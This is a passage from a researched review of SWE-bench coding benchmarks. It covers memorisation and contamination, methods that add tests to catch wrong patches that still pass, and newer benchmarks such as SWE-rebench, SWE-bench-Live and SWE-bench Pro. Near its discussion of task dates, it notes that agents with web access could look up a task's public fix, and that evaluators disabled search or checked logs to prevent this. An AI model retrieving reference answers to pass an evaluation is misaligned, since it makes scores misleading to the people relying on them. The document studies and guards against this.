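OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because it believed that further gains would mostly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. For the longer term, it favoured tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, which cost more but are less likely to leak.

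The Decoder, a news site, suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on the scores of rivals who do well on it. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and Latent Space noted that OpenAI was not leading on the benchmark it recommended.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 technical report on the model's abilities and risks, contains the most detailed defence of the scores. Anthropic accepted that its models had memorised some solutions. In one case the model worked out and tested its own fix, then seemed to recall the reference fix at the end and reproduced its exact helper functions. Anthropic argued that such cases did not explain the new model's 13-point lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

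To test this, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the reference fix and estimate the probability that the patch was memorised. The model looked for signs such as identical comments and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate program searched for copied comments. If either method flagged any attempt by any of the models compared, Anthropic dropped the task for all of them and recalculated the scores. It repeated this for every cut-off on the probability scale. At its reference cut-off, the filter removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks, and the new model's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, leaving a lead of more than 9 points on SWE-bench Verified. The new model also improved on private coding benchmarks, whose tasks could not have been in its training data.

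This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at programming than Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence that 93.9% accurately measures how much it can solve. The filter flags patches that resemble the reference fix, so it could easily miss one that copies only a name like `edit_only`. Anthropic also acknowledged that Mythos Preview's score held steady as the flagged tasks were returned to the set, while the older models' scores fell, which is consistent with the new model having memorised some of the harder tasks. The system card says human engineers had verified that the 500 tasks were solvable, but it doesn't discuss the flaws OpenAI had since found in the tests.

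Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, has defended the use of public code more generally. Press (2026) argued that models could not have been reciting the benchmark's answers when it first appeared, because they scored close to zero. That is a fair point about the models of 2023, which had also trained on public code, but it doesn't rule out memorisation by later and larger models. On Hacker News, Press agreed that a score of 93.9% meant the benchmark was saturated, but said models with lower scores still had room to improve. Another commenter said that a model scoring 90% is clearly better than one scoring 40%, but that nobody can separate reasoning from recall between 90% and 93%. Glaese similarly said that the benchmark still measured a useful ability but that OpenAI no longer trusted improvements beyond about 80%.

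## Adding tests that catch wrong patches

Weak tests are hard to spot by reading, so several teams have started by examining patches that already passed. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) examined 251 patches that GPT-4 had written with the SWE-agent scaffold and that had passed all their tests in the original SWE-bench. Three researchers independently compared each patch with the reference fix. They judged 32 patches incorrect and 37 incomplete, and another 9 changed different files or functions than the developers had. These 78 patches were 31% of the total. On SWE-bench Verified, 25 of the same system's 112 passing patches (22%) were incorrect or incomplete, so the human screening had not solved the problem.

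Comparing code by eye is error-prone, though. One patch listed as incorrect was for a Django issue that asked for a way to go through an ordered set backwards. The developers reversed the dictionary inside the set, while the model reversed the dictionary's keys. Aleithan and colleagues wrote that the two patches produce entirely different outputs, which they could have checked by running both. Reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the outputs should be the same.

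A verdict on one patch also doesn't help grade the next one, so later teams turned to test strengthening, which means adding tests to a task to fail wrong patches that used to pass. The added tests can be used to grade every future patch.

### Looking for a difference in behaviour

The easiest extra tests to add are in the project's other test files, which SWE-bench leaves out. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* ran them on 877 passing patches from three coding tools. This exposed 68 wrong patches, the source of the 7.8% figure for SWE-bench Verified, and lowered the tools' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

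To find wrong patches that pass even the full test suite, the researchers built PatchDiff, which has a language model write tests that distinguish a passing patch from the reference fix. PatchDiff first runs the existing tests and records which functions they call on the way to the code that either patch changed. It selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the changed code. For each function, it prompts GPT-4o mini with both patches and the surrounding code to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. The model gets two chances to repair tests that fail with both. PatchDiff then runs each remaining test 20 times on each patch to exclude tests that give random results.

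In one task from SymPy, a user had switched off automatic evaluation and found that creating the point (1, 2) crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the faulty check for imaginary numbers. A tool called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, and its patch passed. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. SymPy should reject this point, and does with the developers' fix, but accepts it with CodeStory's patch.

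PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Two patches can behave differently and both be correct if the issue leaves a case open, so one researcher examined 77 of the 260 by hand and discussed unclear cases with a colleague. They counted a patch as correct if it met the requirements in the issue without introducing errors. They judged 22 patches wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One of the undecided patches was for an issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, where a user could not save a figure to a file. The tool's patch made saving work, but a reloaded figure no longer had access to its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The reference fix keeps the canvas accessible, but the issue doesn't specify whether a fix must do so.

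The researchers estimated from this sample that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that these had inflated the three tools' scores by about 6 points. They counted every undecidable patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would raise the share of wrong patches to about 31%.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a tool of the same name to write tests that a benchmark could adopt permanently. The tool has GPT-4o choose the files, then the functions, then the lines where new tests belong, and then write the tests. It makes 61 attempts per task, nearly all at settings that make the output more varied. It then runs the new tests on the reference fix and on the patches that coding agents submitted to the public leaderboard. When the reference fix and a submitted patch get different results, two of the researchers read both and decide together whether the original tests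 were too weak.

One task was to make the charting library seaborn handle missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of *x* and *y*. In the developers' test, *x* and *y* values are missing together. UTBoost added a case in which only *x* has missing values. An IBM agent's patch raised an error on this case because it required equal numbers of *x* and *y* values.

UTBoost found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. The rate for the whole benchmark must be lower, since this count covers only tasks found to have weak tests.

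Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a bug in the program that reads the test results. Django sometimes prints a test's name and description on separate lines, and the program mistook the description for the name. In one task it looked for a test called "Regression for #9362". Fixing such errors exposed 79 wrong patches. With both corrections, 11 of 45 agents changed rank on the leaderboard, and the top two, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

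### Inventing wrong patches

UTBoost can find a weak test only if an agent has already submitted a wrong patch that passes it. Two later methods have a model write wrong patches instead. The idea comes from mutation testing, a 1970s technique in which programmers plant small bugs in a program to see whether its tests catch them.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) first has GPT-5 write more tests based on the issue, the reference fix and the existing tests. It then finds relevant code through program slicing, which works out which lines of a program affect one another. Starting from the lines that the reference fix changed, it follows each variable back to where the program sets it and forward to where the program uses it, staying within the function or class. It checks which of these lines the tests run and prompts GPT-5 to write tests that reach the rest.

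A test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right. So in its second stage, SWE-ABS uses GPT-5 to write up to two mutants per task, which are plausible but subtly wrong patches meant to pass the tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and behaves differently from the reference fix. When a wrong mutant passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a new test that the mutant fails and the reference fix passes.

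Astropy reads a data format in which "NO" marks a missing value, and a user had asked for it to accept any mix of upper and lower case. One mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the developers' tests covered only the first two.

GPT-5's initial tests rejected at least one passing patch in 190 tasks. Slicing raised this only to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251, or half the benchmark. Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the final tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents as of the end of 2025 and rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

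Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, first use wrong patches to measure how weak the tests are. Their tool, PROBE, makes variants of the reference fix by applying 32 standard edits, such as reversing a condition or skipping a loop, and by asking GPT-5 mini for ten plausible but slightly wrong versions. It removes variants that seem to behave like the original and runs the task's tests on the rest. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one wrong variant passed. GPT-5 mini's versions account for nearly all of this, since the standard edits passed the tests in only 50 tasks. In a sample the researchers studied by hand, just over half of the gaps in the tests arose because the tests tried too few inputs.

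Django task 11276 shows how PROBE turns such a gap into a test. Django's `escape()` function replaces characters that have a special meaning on web pages with codes that browsers show as ordinary text. It used to write an apostrophe as `&#39;`. The issue asked Django to switch to Python's own escaping function, which writes `&#x27;`. Browsers treat the two codes alike, so the change looks harmless.

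However, Django's `urlize()` function finds web addresses in text and turns them into links. If the text is already escaped, `urlize()` has to change the codes back first, and it recognised only the old code for an apostrophe. The developers therefore updated both functions, but a coding agent called Trae updated only `escape()`, so an address containing an apostrophe could become a broken link. Trae's patch passed because the developers' tests check that `escape()` outputs the new code but never pass that output to `urlize()`.

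PROBE made a variant of the reference fix that changed the `urlize()` part. The variant passed every existing test, so none of them checked that part. PROBE then showed GPT-5 mini the reference fix and the variant, and asked for tests that only the reference fix would pass. The new test escapes text containing a web address, passes the result to `urlize()` and compares the final link with the correct one. Trae's patch fails this test and is hard to defend, because it breaks a feature that worked before.

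PROBE produced 1,014 such tests for 211 tasks. Li and colleagues ran them on patches from ten leading agents and rejected 329 patches, about 8.5% of those that had passed. The agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points. Two of the researchers examined 66 of the rejected patches and judged all of them wrong except for one ambiguous case.

### How many passing patches are wrong

The four methods give quite different figures for SWE-bench Verified.

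| Method | Passing patches examined | Share found wrong | Change in score | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | 877 from 3 tools | 11% (estimate) | about −6 points on average | 77 of 260 patches that behaved differently |
| UTBoost | 584 on 26 tasks with weak tests | 16% | −1.4 points for the leader, including the log errors | the disagreements between patch and reference fix |
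| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 20% | −14.6 points on average | the new tests for all 500 tasks |
| PROBE | about 3,850 from 10 agents | 8.5% | −6.6 points on average | 66 of 329 rejected patches |

The choice of agents may explain some of the spread, but not all of it. Seven agents appear in both the SWE-ABS and PROBE results with the same original scores. SWE-ABS lowers their scores by 14.8 points on average and PROBE by 7.3. Either SWE-ABS catches about twice as many wrong patches or it also rejects many correct ones. It uses a stronger model than PROBE, which would help it find more real errors, but nobody has compared the two sets of rejections patch by patch.

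The two methods agree more closely on how the agents rank. Both put the same six of the seven agents in the same order, which differs from their order on the original leaderboard. For example, both move Atlassian's agent below two that it had tied with or beaten. They disagree only about the original leader, a version of Trae, which stays ahead of the other six under PROBE but falls behind two of them under SWE-ABS. Some of these gaps are only one or two tasks, so the agreement may be partly luck.

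Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost on the same ten agents, using GPT-5 mini in place of GPT-4o. UTBoost rejected 129 patches and PROBE rejected 329, but they had only 14 in common. Unless many of the rejections are mistaken, each method must be missing a lot of wrong patches.

These percentages are shares of the patches that passed. The rate of wrong acceptance, *a* in the formula for a benchmark score, is a share of the wrong patches, and it is higher. The original leader passed 394 tasks and failed 106. SWE-ABS rejects 83 of its passing patches. If those rejections are right, the leader wrote at most 83 + 106 = 189 wrong patches, and the original tests accepted at least 44% of them. The same calculation with PROBE's 32 rejections gives at least 23%.

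In the PatchDiff study, 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the reference fix. Li and colleagues cite this as the share that are incorrect, which is too high because a patch can behave differently and still be correct.

### When a correct patch differs from the reference fix

These methods all treat the reference fix as the standard. A new test has to pass on it, so anything the developers' code happens to do can become a requirement. PatchDiff's hand check suggests this is a serious problem, since 51 of the 77 differences concerned points that the available evidence could not settle. Turning those differences into tests would reject patches that nobody can show to be wrong. Adding tests also does nothing for correct patches that the benchmark's overly strict tests already reject.

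SWE-ABS tries to keep its tests from depending on incidental details of the reference fix. After GPT-5 writes the first tests, SWE-ABS prompts it again to look for details it copied from the fix, such as the exact text of an error message or an order that the issue doesn't require. GPT-5 then makes those tests more general and checks that the reference fix still passes.

In one Astropy task, the developers had corrected a misleading error message about missing columns in a table of measurements over time. GPT-5's first test required one exact error message. The rewritten test looks for the words "expected", "found" and "first column" and the names of the two columns involved. It accepts more wordings, but it would still reject a clear message such as "the first column must be 'time', not 'flux'".

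As a second safeguard, SWE-ABS uses mutants that turn out to be equivalent to the reference fix. If one of them fails a new test, the test must be too strict, so GPT-5 loosens it. But SWE-ABS is designed to generate wrong patches and produces correct ones only by accident. The example that Yu, Cao and colleagues publish differs from the reference fix only in a comment. A mutant like that can't show whether a test would accept a solution that works in another way.

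The researchers therefore inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 tasks whose tests still enforced details of the reference fix. One came from pytest, a testing tool that crashed when displaying binary data under a strict setting. The developers' fix also happened to shorten the displayed value to 42 characters, and the new test required that limit. The researchers corrected the 53 tasks before calculating their results. Excluding those tasks instead would lower the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 (15.2%).

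Yu, Cao and colleagues report this as an error rate of 10.6% (53 of 500 tasks). That rate makes the automatic safeguards look better than they are, because the new tests reject nothing in half of the tasks. Of the 251 tasks where the new tests do reject something, 45 (18%) had needed correction by hand.

Some of the remaining rejections are convincing. In a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from code, an agent's patch makes Sphinx print the valid Python expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, a syntax error. Others are debatable, including the paper's leading example. One Django issue was a request for a simpler way to pass a database password to another program. The reference fix first converts the password to text, while 25 submitted patches pass it on unchanged, so they fail if the password is stored as a number. The request was about how to pass the password, and PatchDiff's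 researchers might well have classed these patches as undecidable. Yu, Cao and colleagues sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found mostly faulty logic and incomplete fixes. But their scheme had no category for a correct patch, so we can't tell from it how many rejections were justified.

PROBE runs each new test on rewritten versions of the reference fix, for instance with different variable names or loops written another way. It discards tests that fail on any of these and has a model screen the rest for details specific to the reference fix. This stage removed about 23% of the candidate tests. The rewriting catches tests that depend on how the code is written, but not tests that demand unnecessary behaviour, because all the rewritten versions behave the same way. A fix that cuts text off at 42 characters still does so after someone renames its variables. Only the model's screening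 could have stopped the pytest test.

Even so, the hand check of PROBE's rejections is the best evidence so far that a model can strengthen tests without making them unfair. The checkers found one doubtful case in 66, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%, though they were judging their own tool.

These safeguards matter more for training data than for benchmarks. SWE-ABS costs about $2.50 per task in model fees, compared with $1.60 for UTBoost. Using SWE-ABS to strengthen the 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2 would cost about $80,000, which a large AI company can easily afford. But that doesn't include the hand inspection, which would be much harder to extend to so many tasks. Without it, some of the new tests would train models to copy arbitrary choices made by the programmers who wrote the original code.

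### How well models write tests

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how reliable model-written tests are when nobody corrects them. The researchers collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks from three newer benchmarks. They counted the 27,749 patches that passed the official tests as correct and the other 54,830 as incorrect. Coding agents then wrote their own tests for each task, and the researchers ran those tests on the unfixed code, the reference fix and all the patches.

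The table gives results for four of the 12 systems. The first column of figures is the share of tasks in which the tests failed on the unfixed code and passed on the reference fix. The last column is the share in which the tests also classified every patch correctly.

| Model | Unfixed code fails, reference fix passes | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
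| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is a strict measure because a task has about 133 patches on average and one wrong verdict counts as a failure. The differences between the first three models in that column are also small enough that they could be due to chance. The two middle columns better show how the tests would work as graders. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests catch almost nine in ten incorrect patches but also reject half of the correct ones.

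A high rejection rate is easy to get, because tests that fail every patch reject all the incorrect ones. Kimi K3's tests distinguished the unfixed code from the reference fix in only a third of the tasks, yet they rejected 80% of the incorrect patches. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most balanced of the 12 systems, with tests that rejected 74% of incorrect patches and accepted 76% of correct ones.

These figures probably understate what the same models could do with a method like SWE-ABS, which gives the model a reference fix to run its tests on. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks in which every system they tried could reproduce the bug, so the results describe fairly hard tasks.

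The official tests can be arbitrary too, even though Lu and colleagues had a model and human reviewers remove tasks with poor tests. One task concerns a bug in Caddy, a web server, which failed to start when its default setting listed more than one network address. The official tests check the order of the addresses, and GPT-5.6 Sol's tests require an error when the list is empty. The issue specifies neither. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accept one patch that the official tests reject and reject another that they accept. Better tests can't resolve such a disagreement unless someone also adds the missing requirements to the problem statement.

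Models can learn to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained two versions of a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to imitate examples of test writing, using the same amount of data for each. The first version learned from tests that distinguished the unfixed code from the reference fix, and the second from tests that also judged other patches well. The second version's tests accepted 50.3% of correct patches, compared with 44.0% for the first, and rejected 64.4% of incorrect patches, compared with 59.0%.

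Training a model to write tests also seems to help it fix bugs. When trained on twice as many of the better examples, the model solved an average of 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 67.5% for a version trained only on repair examples. But the repair-only version was trained on only about a third as much data in total, so some of the gain may come from more training.

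## Collecting new tasks over time: SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live

A model can't have memorised the fix for a bug that nobody had reported when its training ended. In May 2025 two teams published benchmarks that rely on this, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live. Both turn recent GitHub issues into tasks in the SWE-bench format and record when each issue appeared, so that users can check whether it is newer than a model's training data. The most exact check would use the training cutoff, the date of the newest training data, but developers don't always disclose it. SWE-rebench instead uses the model's release date, which is more cautious because it comes after the cutoff.

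The approach only works if collecting tasks takes little enough effort to repeat. The slowest step is installing each project with the right versions of the software it depends on, so that its tests run. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took over 200 hours of manual work for the training set SWE-Gym. The SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live teams both gave the job to language models.

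### SWE-rebench

*SWE-rebench*, by Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues at the cloud company Nebius (2025), started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python projects. It kept the merged ones that resolved a single issue, changed both code and tests, and touched at most 15 files, which left about 153,400. The single-issue rule should exclude tasks like the SymPy one in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests covered two issues that the problem statement left out.

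The model Qwen2.5-72B then read each project's README and setup files and wrote up to three installation recipes. If a recipe failed, the model read the error log and tried to correct it. This gave a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the projects. The usual admission check left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects. The team also recorded the exact version of every dependency so that later releases can't break a task.

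Badertdinov and colleagues labelled these tasks with a model, and no person read them. To approximate the 2024 human screening, they trained Qwen2.5-72B on more than 3,800 examples labelled by OpenAI's annotators, then compared its labels with the annotators' on 413 others. The model's labels matched the annotators' 67% of the time on whether the tests were fair, compared with 56% for labelling every test fair. They matched 79% of the time on whether the issue was clear, which is no better than labelling every issue clear (80%). The model identified only 42% of the tests that annotators had marked as bad. The team published the labels so that users could filter by them, but did not use the test or issue labels to choose tasks for its own benchmark.

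SWE-rebench selected its benchmark tasks with simple rules. Each issue had to date from 2025, be in English and contain between 16 and 1,000 words. The reference fix could change at most three files, and a language model had to rate the task as not too difficult. Another rule dropped tasks whose tests fail before the fix because a name is missing. SWE-bench had a similar filter, but it ran some projects with detailed error output switched off, which can hide these errors. The rules left 294 tasks from 169 projects, compared with 12 projects in SWE-bench.

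Nebius itself runs every ordinary model on the benchmark, five times per task, with the same scaffold and prompts. The public leaderboard, SWE-rebench (2026), lets readers choose a range of dates and marks a result in red if any task in that range is older than the model. Since February 2026, some problem statements also include the names and signatures of functions that the tests call, so that a correct patch doesn't fail because it names a function differently.

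A spring 2026 update to SWE-rebench added 110 tasks from March, April and part of May, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026). The team also moved from small monthly batches to larger, less frequent ones. In June, Andriushchenko released a set of 860 tasks, all still in Python (*SWE-rebench leaderboard*, 2026).

### SWE-bench-Live

Zhang, He and colleagues at Microsoft drew on better-known projects. They began with 8,577 Python projects that had more than 1,000 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and kept the 2,609 with enough activity and a valid open-source licence. From these, they collected issues created since January 2024 whose pull requests also changed tests.

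SWE-bench-Live's installation program, RepoLaunch, works more like a human developer. One language-model agent finds the setup instructions, picks a base system and types commands until the project's tests run. A second agent runs the tests again and sends any failures back to the first. Old code often breaks with new versions of its dependencies, so RepoLaunch only lets the agent install package versions that existed when the code was written.

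The team ran the admission check several times and dropped tasks whose results varied, which removes tests that pass or fail at random. The procedure does not check whether the problem statement is clear or the tests are fair. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, with issues dated up to April 2025, and the team planned to add more every month.

### Why scores are lower on new tasks

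Both teams found that models did much worse on their tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, and suggested that this was partly because the models were familiar with the older benchmark. The table compares some of their results with GPT-4o's scores before and after OpenAI's 2024 screening.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Other benchmark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 19.3% (SWE-bench-Live) | 2.2 |
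| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% (SWE-rebench) | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% (SWE-rebench) | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% (SWE-rebench) | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 16% (original SWE-bench) | 2.1 |

The last row suggests that screening could also explain the gaps. The original SWE-bench is as old as SWE-bench Verified and comes from the same projects, so memorisation can't easily explain why GPT-4o did twice as well on the screened version. Most of that difference came from removing tasks with unclear statements or unfair tests. SWE-bench-Live has had no such screening, so we would expect roughly a twofold gap even if no model had memorised anything. SWE-rebench's rules remove some bad tasks, so memorisation may explain more of DeepSeek's results there. But according to its website, some remaining tasks may be badly described or impossible to solve, which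 may lower scores.

The new tasks also require larger fixes, which makes them harder regardless of their age. In SWE-bench-Live, the median reference fix changes 24 lines and the average is 103, while SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small fixes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files or exceeded 100 lines.

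SWE-bench-Live isn't a clean comparison for this model either, because most of its issues are older than the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet the team used, which dates from February 2025. Under SWE-rebench's rule, the result would carry a warning. However, Claude's success rate showed no clear trend by issue date. If a year on GitHub were enough for a model to memorise a fix, Claude should have done better on issues from early 2024 than on those from early 2025. This doesn't rule out memorisation on SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks have been public for longer and people have copied and discussed them far more.

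Zhang, He and colleagues also compared 216 new tasks from projects that SWE-bench already used with 1,103 from other projects. Claude solved 23.0% of the first group and 18.9% of the second, even though the other projects were smaller and should have been easier to navigate. The researchers took this as a sign that agents are tuned to SWE-bench's projects, but with only 216 tasks in the first group, the difference could be due to chance. Even on new tasks from SWE-bench's projects, Claude's score was little more than half its score on SWE-bench Verified.

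Comparing two models on the same tasks avoids some of these problems, because hard tasks and bad tests affect both. DeepSeek's March 2025 version beat its predecessor by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-rebench, it trailed by 0.6 points on the March and April tasks and led by 2.6 on the January tasks. The published percentages imply batches of 117 and 105 tasks, too few to show whether the improvement was confined to the older benchmark.

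Later batches were smaller and varied more. AI-Radar (2026) reported that the open model GLM-5 solved 42.1% of SWE-rebench's 48 tasks from January 2026 and 62.8% of its 57 tasks from February. Between the two batches, the team removed a limit of 80 steps per attempt, dropped the worked example from the prompt and added the function names, so nobody can tell how much of the 20-point rise came from the tasks themselves. The rise is about as large as the gaps that the two teams attributed partly to contamination.

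The leaderboard's margins of error don't account for the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 led in February with 65.3%, plus or minus 0.7, but that margin measures only how much its score varied across five runs on the same 57 tasks. A different set of 57 tasks would typically move the score by about 6 points, and the top ten entries were within 5.3 points of one another. Because they attempted the same tasks, the ranking is somewhat more reliable than the scores, but not reliable enough to separate entries with similar scores.

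### Looking for memorised answers

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested directly for memorisation by giving models only the text of an issue and asking which file contained the bug. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on projects outside SWE-bench.

The 53% shows how often a model can name the buggy file without having seen the task. Issues often include an error message that names a file, and file names tend to follow conventions. The additional 23 points suggest that models know SWE-bench's projects unusually well, but they might know the tasks themselves or just the layout of Django, which supplies nearly half of the tasks. A programmer who has used Django for years could also guess many of the files. Naming the right file also doesn't show that a model knows the fix.

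In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for more specific knowledge by revealing each issue to a model piece by piece, while human experts checked whether the model mentioned details it had not yet been given. Every model they tested did so on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and produced parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which is open to the same doubt as the file-naming study. The 18% figure is harder to explain by general knowledge, although a competent model will sometimes guess a one-line fix.

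They then disguised the projects to measure how much familiarity helps. Their program renames files, classes and functions consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also rewords the issue, reorders the code and rewrites the part near the bug without changing what it does. The program then translates the model's patch back for grading. The disguise lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Rewording the issue had almost no effect, while renaming alone lowered scores by 6 to 7 points for the three models on which it was tested separately. On one disguised Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch.

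To check whether the disguise makes any task harder, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks newer than the model. It solved 17.3% with and without the disguise, and they concluded that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder to solve. This is weak evidence, because 17.3% is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. A similar drop on the new tasks would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The number of steps is better evidence, because the disguise made the model take 76% more steps on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the new tasks. So the model did rely on knowing the old projects, though some of that knowledge is ordinary familiarity with popular libraries, which users want a coding model to have.

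Cross-Context Verification, the method with which Song found Claude Opus 4.6 repeating the same patch on two Django tasks, tries to detect recall of a particular solution. It combines the patches from a task's five sessions into one score:

contamination score = 0.5 × *g* + 0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.2 × (1 − *s*).

Here *g* is the patches' average similarity to the reference fix, *d* is how much they differ from one another, and *s* is how much their similarity to the reference fix varies. Song counts a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination. Of nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the two Django tasks scored 1.00 and 0.96, another scored 0.64, and the other six scored 0.53 or less.

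Song describes this as perfect separation between memorised and reasoned solutions. But the scores determined which tasks counted as memorised, so the two groups could not have overlapped. Under the labels Song assigned beforehand, one suspected task scored lower than a task chosen for its faulty tests. The model wrote its patch without any analysis on all three high-scoring tasks and only on those, which gives the distinction some independent support.

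A more basic problem is that both Django fixes are too short to vary much, while Song chose the comparison tasks partly because most systems fail them. A fairer comparison would use easy tasks that are newer than the model, which SWE-rebench could supply. The method can also miss contamination, since a model that has memorized only a name like `edit_only` could still write five different patches.

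Together these studies make it very likely that models have memorised some of SWE-bench Verified. None of them shows how many points this adds to a score.

### What a recent date doesn't fix

The hidden tests of a new task also come from a pull request, so they can be as weak or as strict as those of an old one. Strict tests may reject more correct patches in a fresh benchmark, because a model can't pass them by remembering the name they require. SWE-rebench now adds function names to the problem statement for some tasks, which helps correct patches pass but doesn't help the tests catch wrong ones.

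Dates also protect only against what a model learned in training. By the time an issue becomes a task, its fix is already public on GitHub, and an agent with web access could look it up. SWE-rebench therefore turns off web search for the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. A third tool, Junie, had no such setting, so the team checked by hand that it had not searched beyond the task's original repository. The fix can also be inside the task's own files. Some SWE-bench environments included the project's later history, which Song had to delete before running the experiment.

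New tasks also become potentially contaminated quickly. The February 2026 leaderboard includes a version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March, so its result is potentially contaminated under the benchmark's own rule. A model released days after a task appeared has almost certainly not trained on it, but one released a year later may have. Replacing the tasks solves this but makes scores harder to compare over time, since a higher score on a later batch may only mean that the batch was easier.

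A task's date matters in training mainly for keeping benchmark tasks out of the training set. The automatic installation and the filter for missing names are more useful for training, because they work on thousands of tasks without anyone reading them. Nebius released all 21,336 of its tasks for training and later built the larger SWE-rebench V2.

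## SWE-bench Pro: rewritten task descriptions and held-out code

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep collecting new tasks so that models won't have trained on them. SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, instead tries to avoid contamination by using code that AI developers have legal or practical reasons not to train on. Scale AI also had people add the missing details to vague issues, which OpenAI's 2024 screening had discarded.

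Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained projects, divided into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Source of the code | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | open source with copyleft licences | anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | open source with copyleft licences | tasks and scores are private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | private code bought from startups | tasks are private, scores are public |

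A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, lets anyone copy and change a program but requires anyone who distributes the result to release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this condition to keep the code out of commercial training sets. The protection is weak because the code is still on GitHub, and the licence only helps if a model developer chooses to filter by it.

Private code is better protected from contamination, and models did worse on it. *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale Labs' results page, shows Claude Opus 4.1 falling from 22.7% on the public set to 17.8% on the commercial set, and GPT-5 falling from 23.1% to 14.9%. With only 276 commercial tasks, Claude's drop could be due to chance, though GPT-5's is probably too large for that. Neither drop measures contamination, because the startups' code may be harder to work with. The held-out set is more similar to the public one,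 but its projects are also on GitHub. Comparing those two sets could therefore reveal that a developer had tuned a model to the public tasks, but not that the model had memorised open-source code in general.

The tasks are also larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. Deng and colleagues left out the smallest fixes, and the remaining reference fixes change 107 lines across four files on average. The tasks include Go, JavaScript and TypeScript code as well as Python. A cap of about 100 tasks per project keeps any one project from dominating the benchmark the way Django dominates SWE-bench Verified.

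### Writing down what the tests require

Scale AI built its tasks from commits, the saved versions in a project's history, instead of from issues. It looked for pairs of consecutive commits where the later one fixed a bug or added a feature and came with new tests. Commit messages are often short or missing, so somebody had to write most of the task description.

Software engineers set up each project's environment by hand until its tests ran. A program then ran the reference fix several times and excluded tests whose results varied. Other people wrote the task descriptions. Reviewers then read the fail-to-pass tests and removed any that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. If no tests were left, they dropped the task.

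Each task description has up to three parts. The problem statement reads like a GitHub issue. A list of requirements adds details that the tests check, such as the exact text of an error message. If a task needs new functions or classes, an interface section gives the names the tests use.

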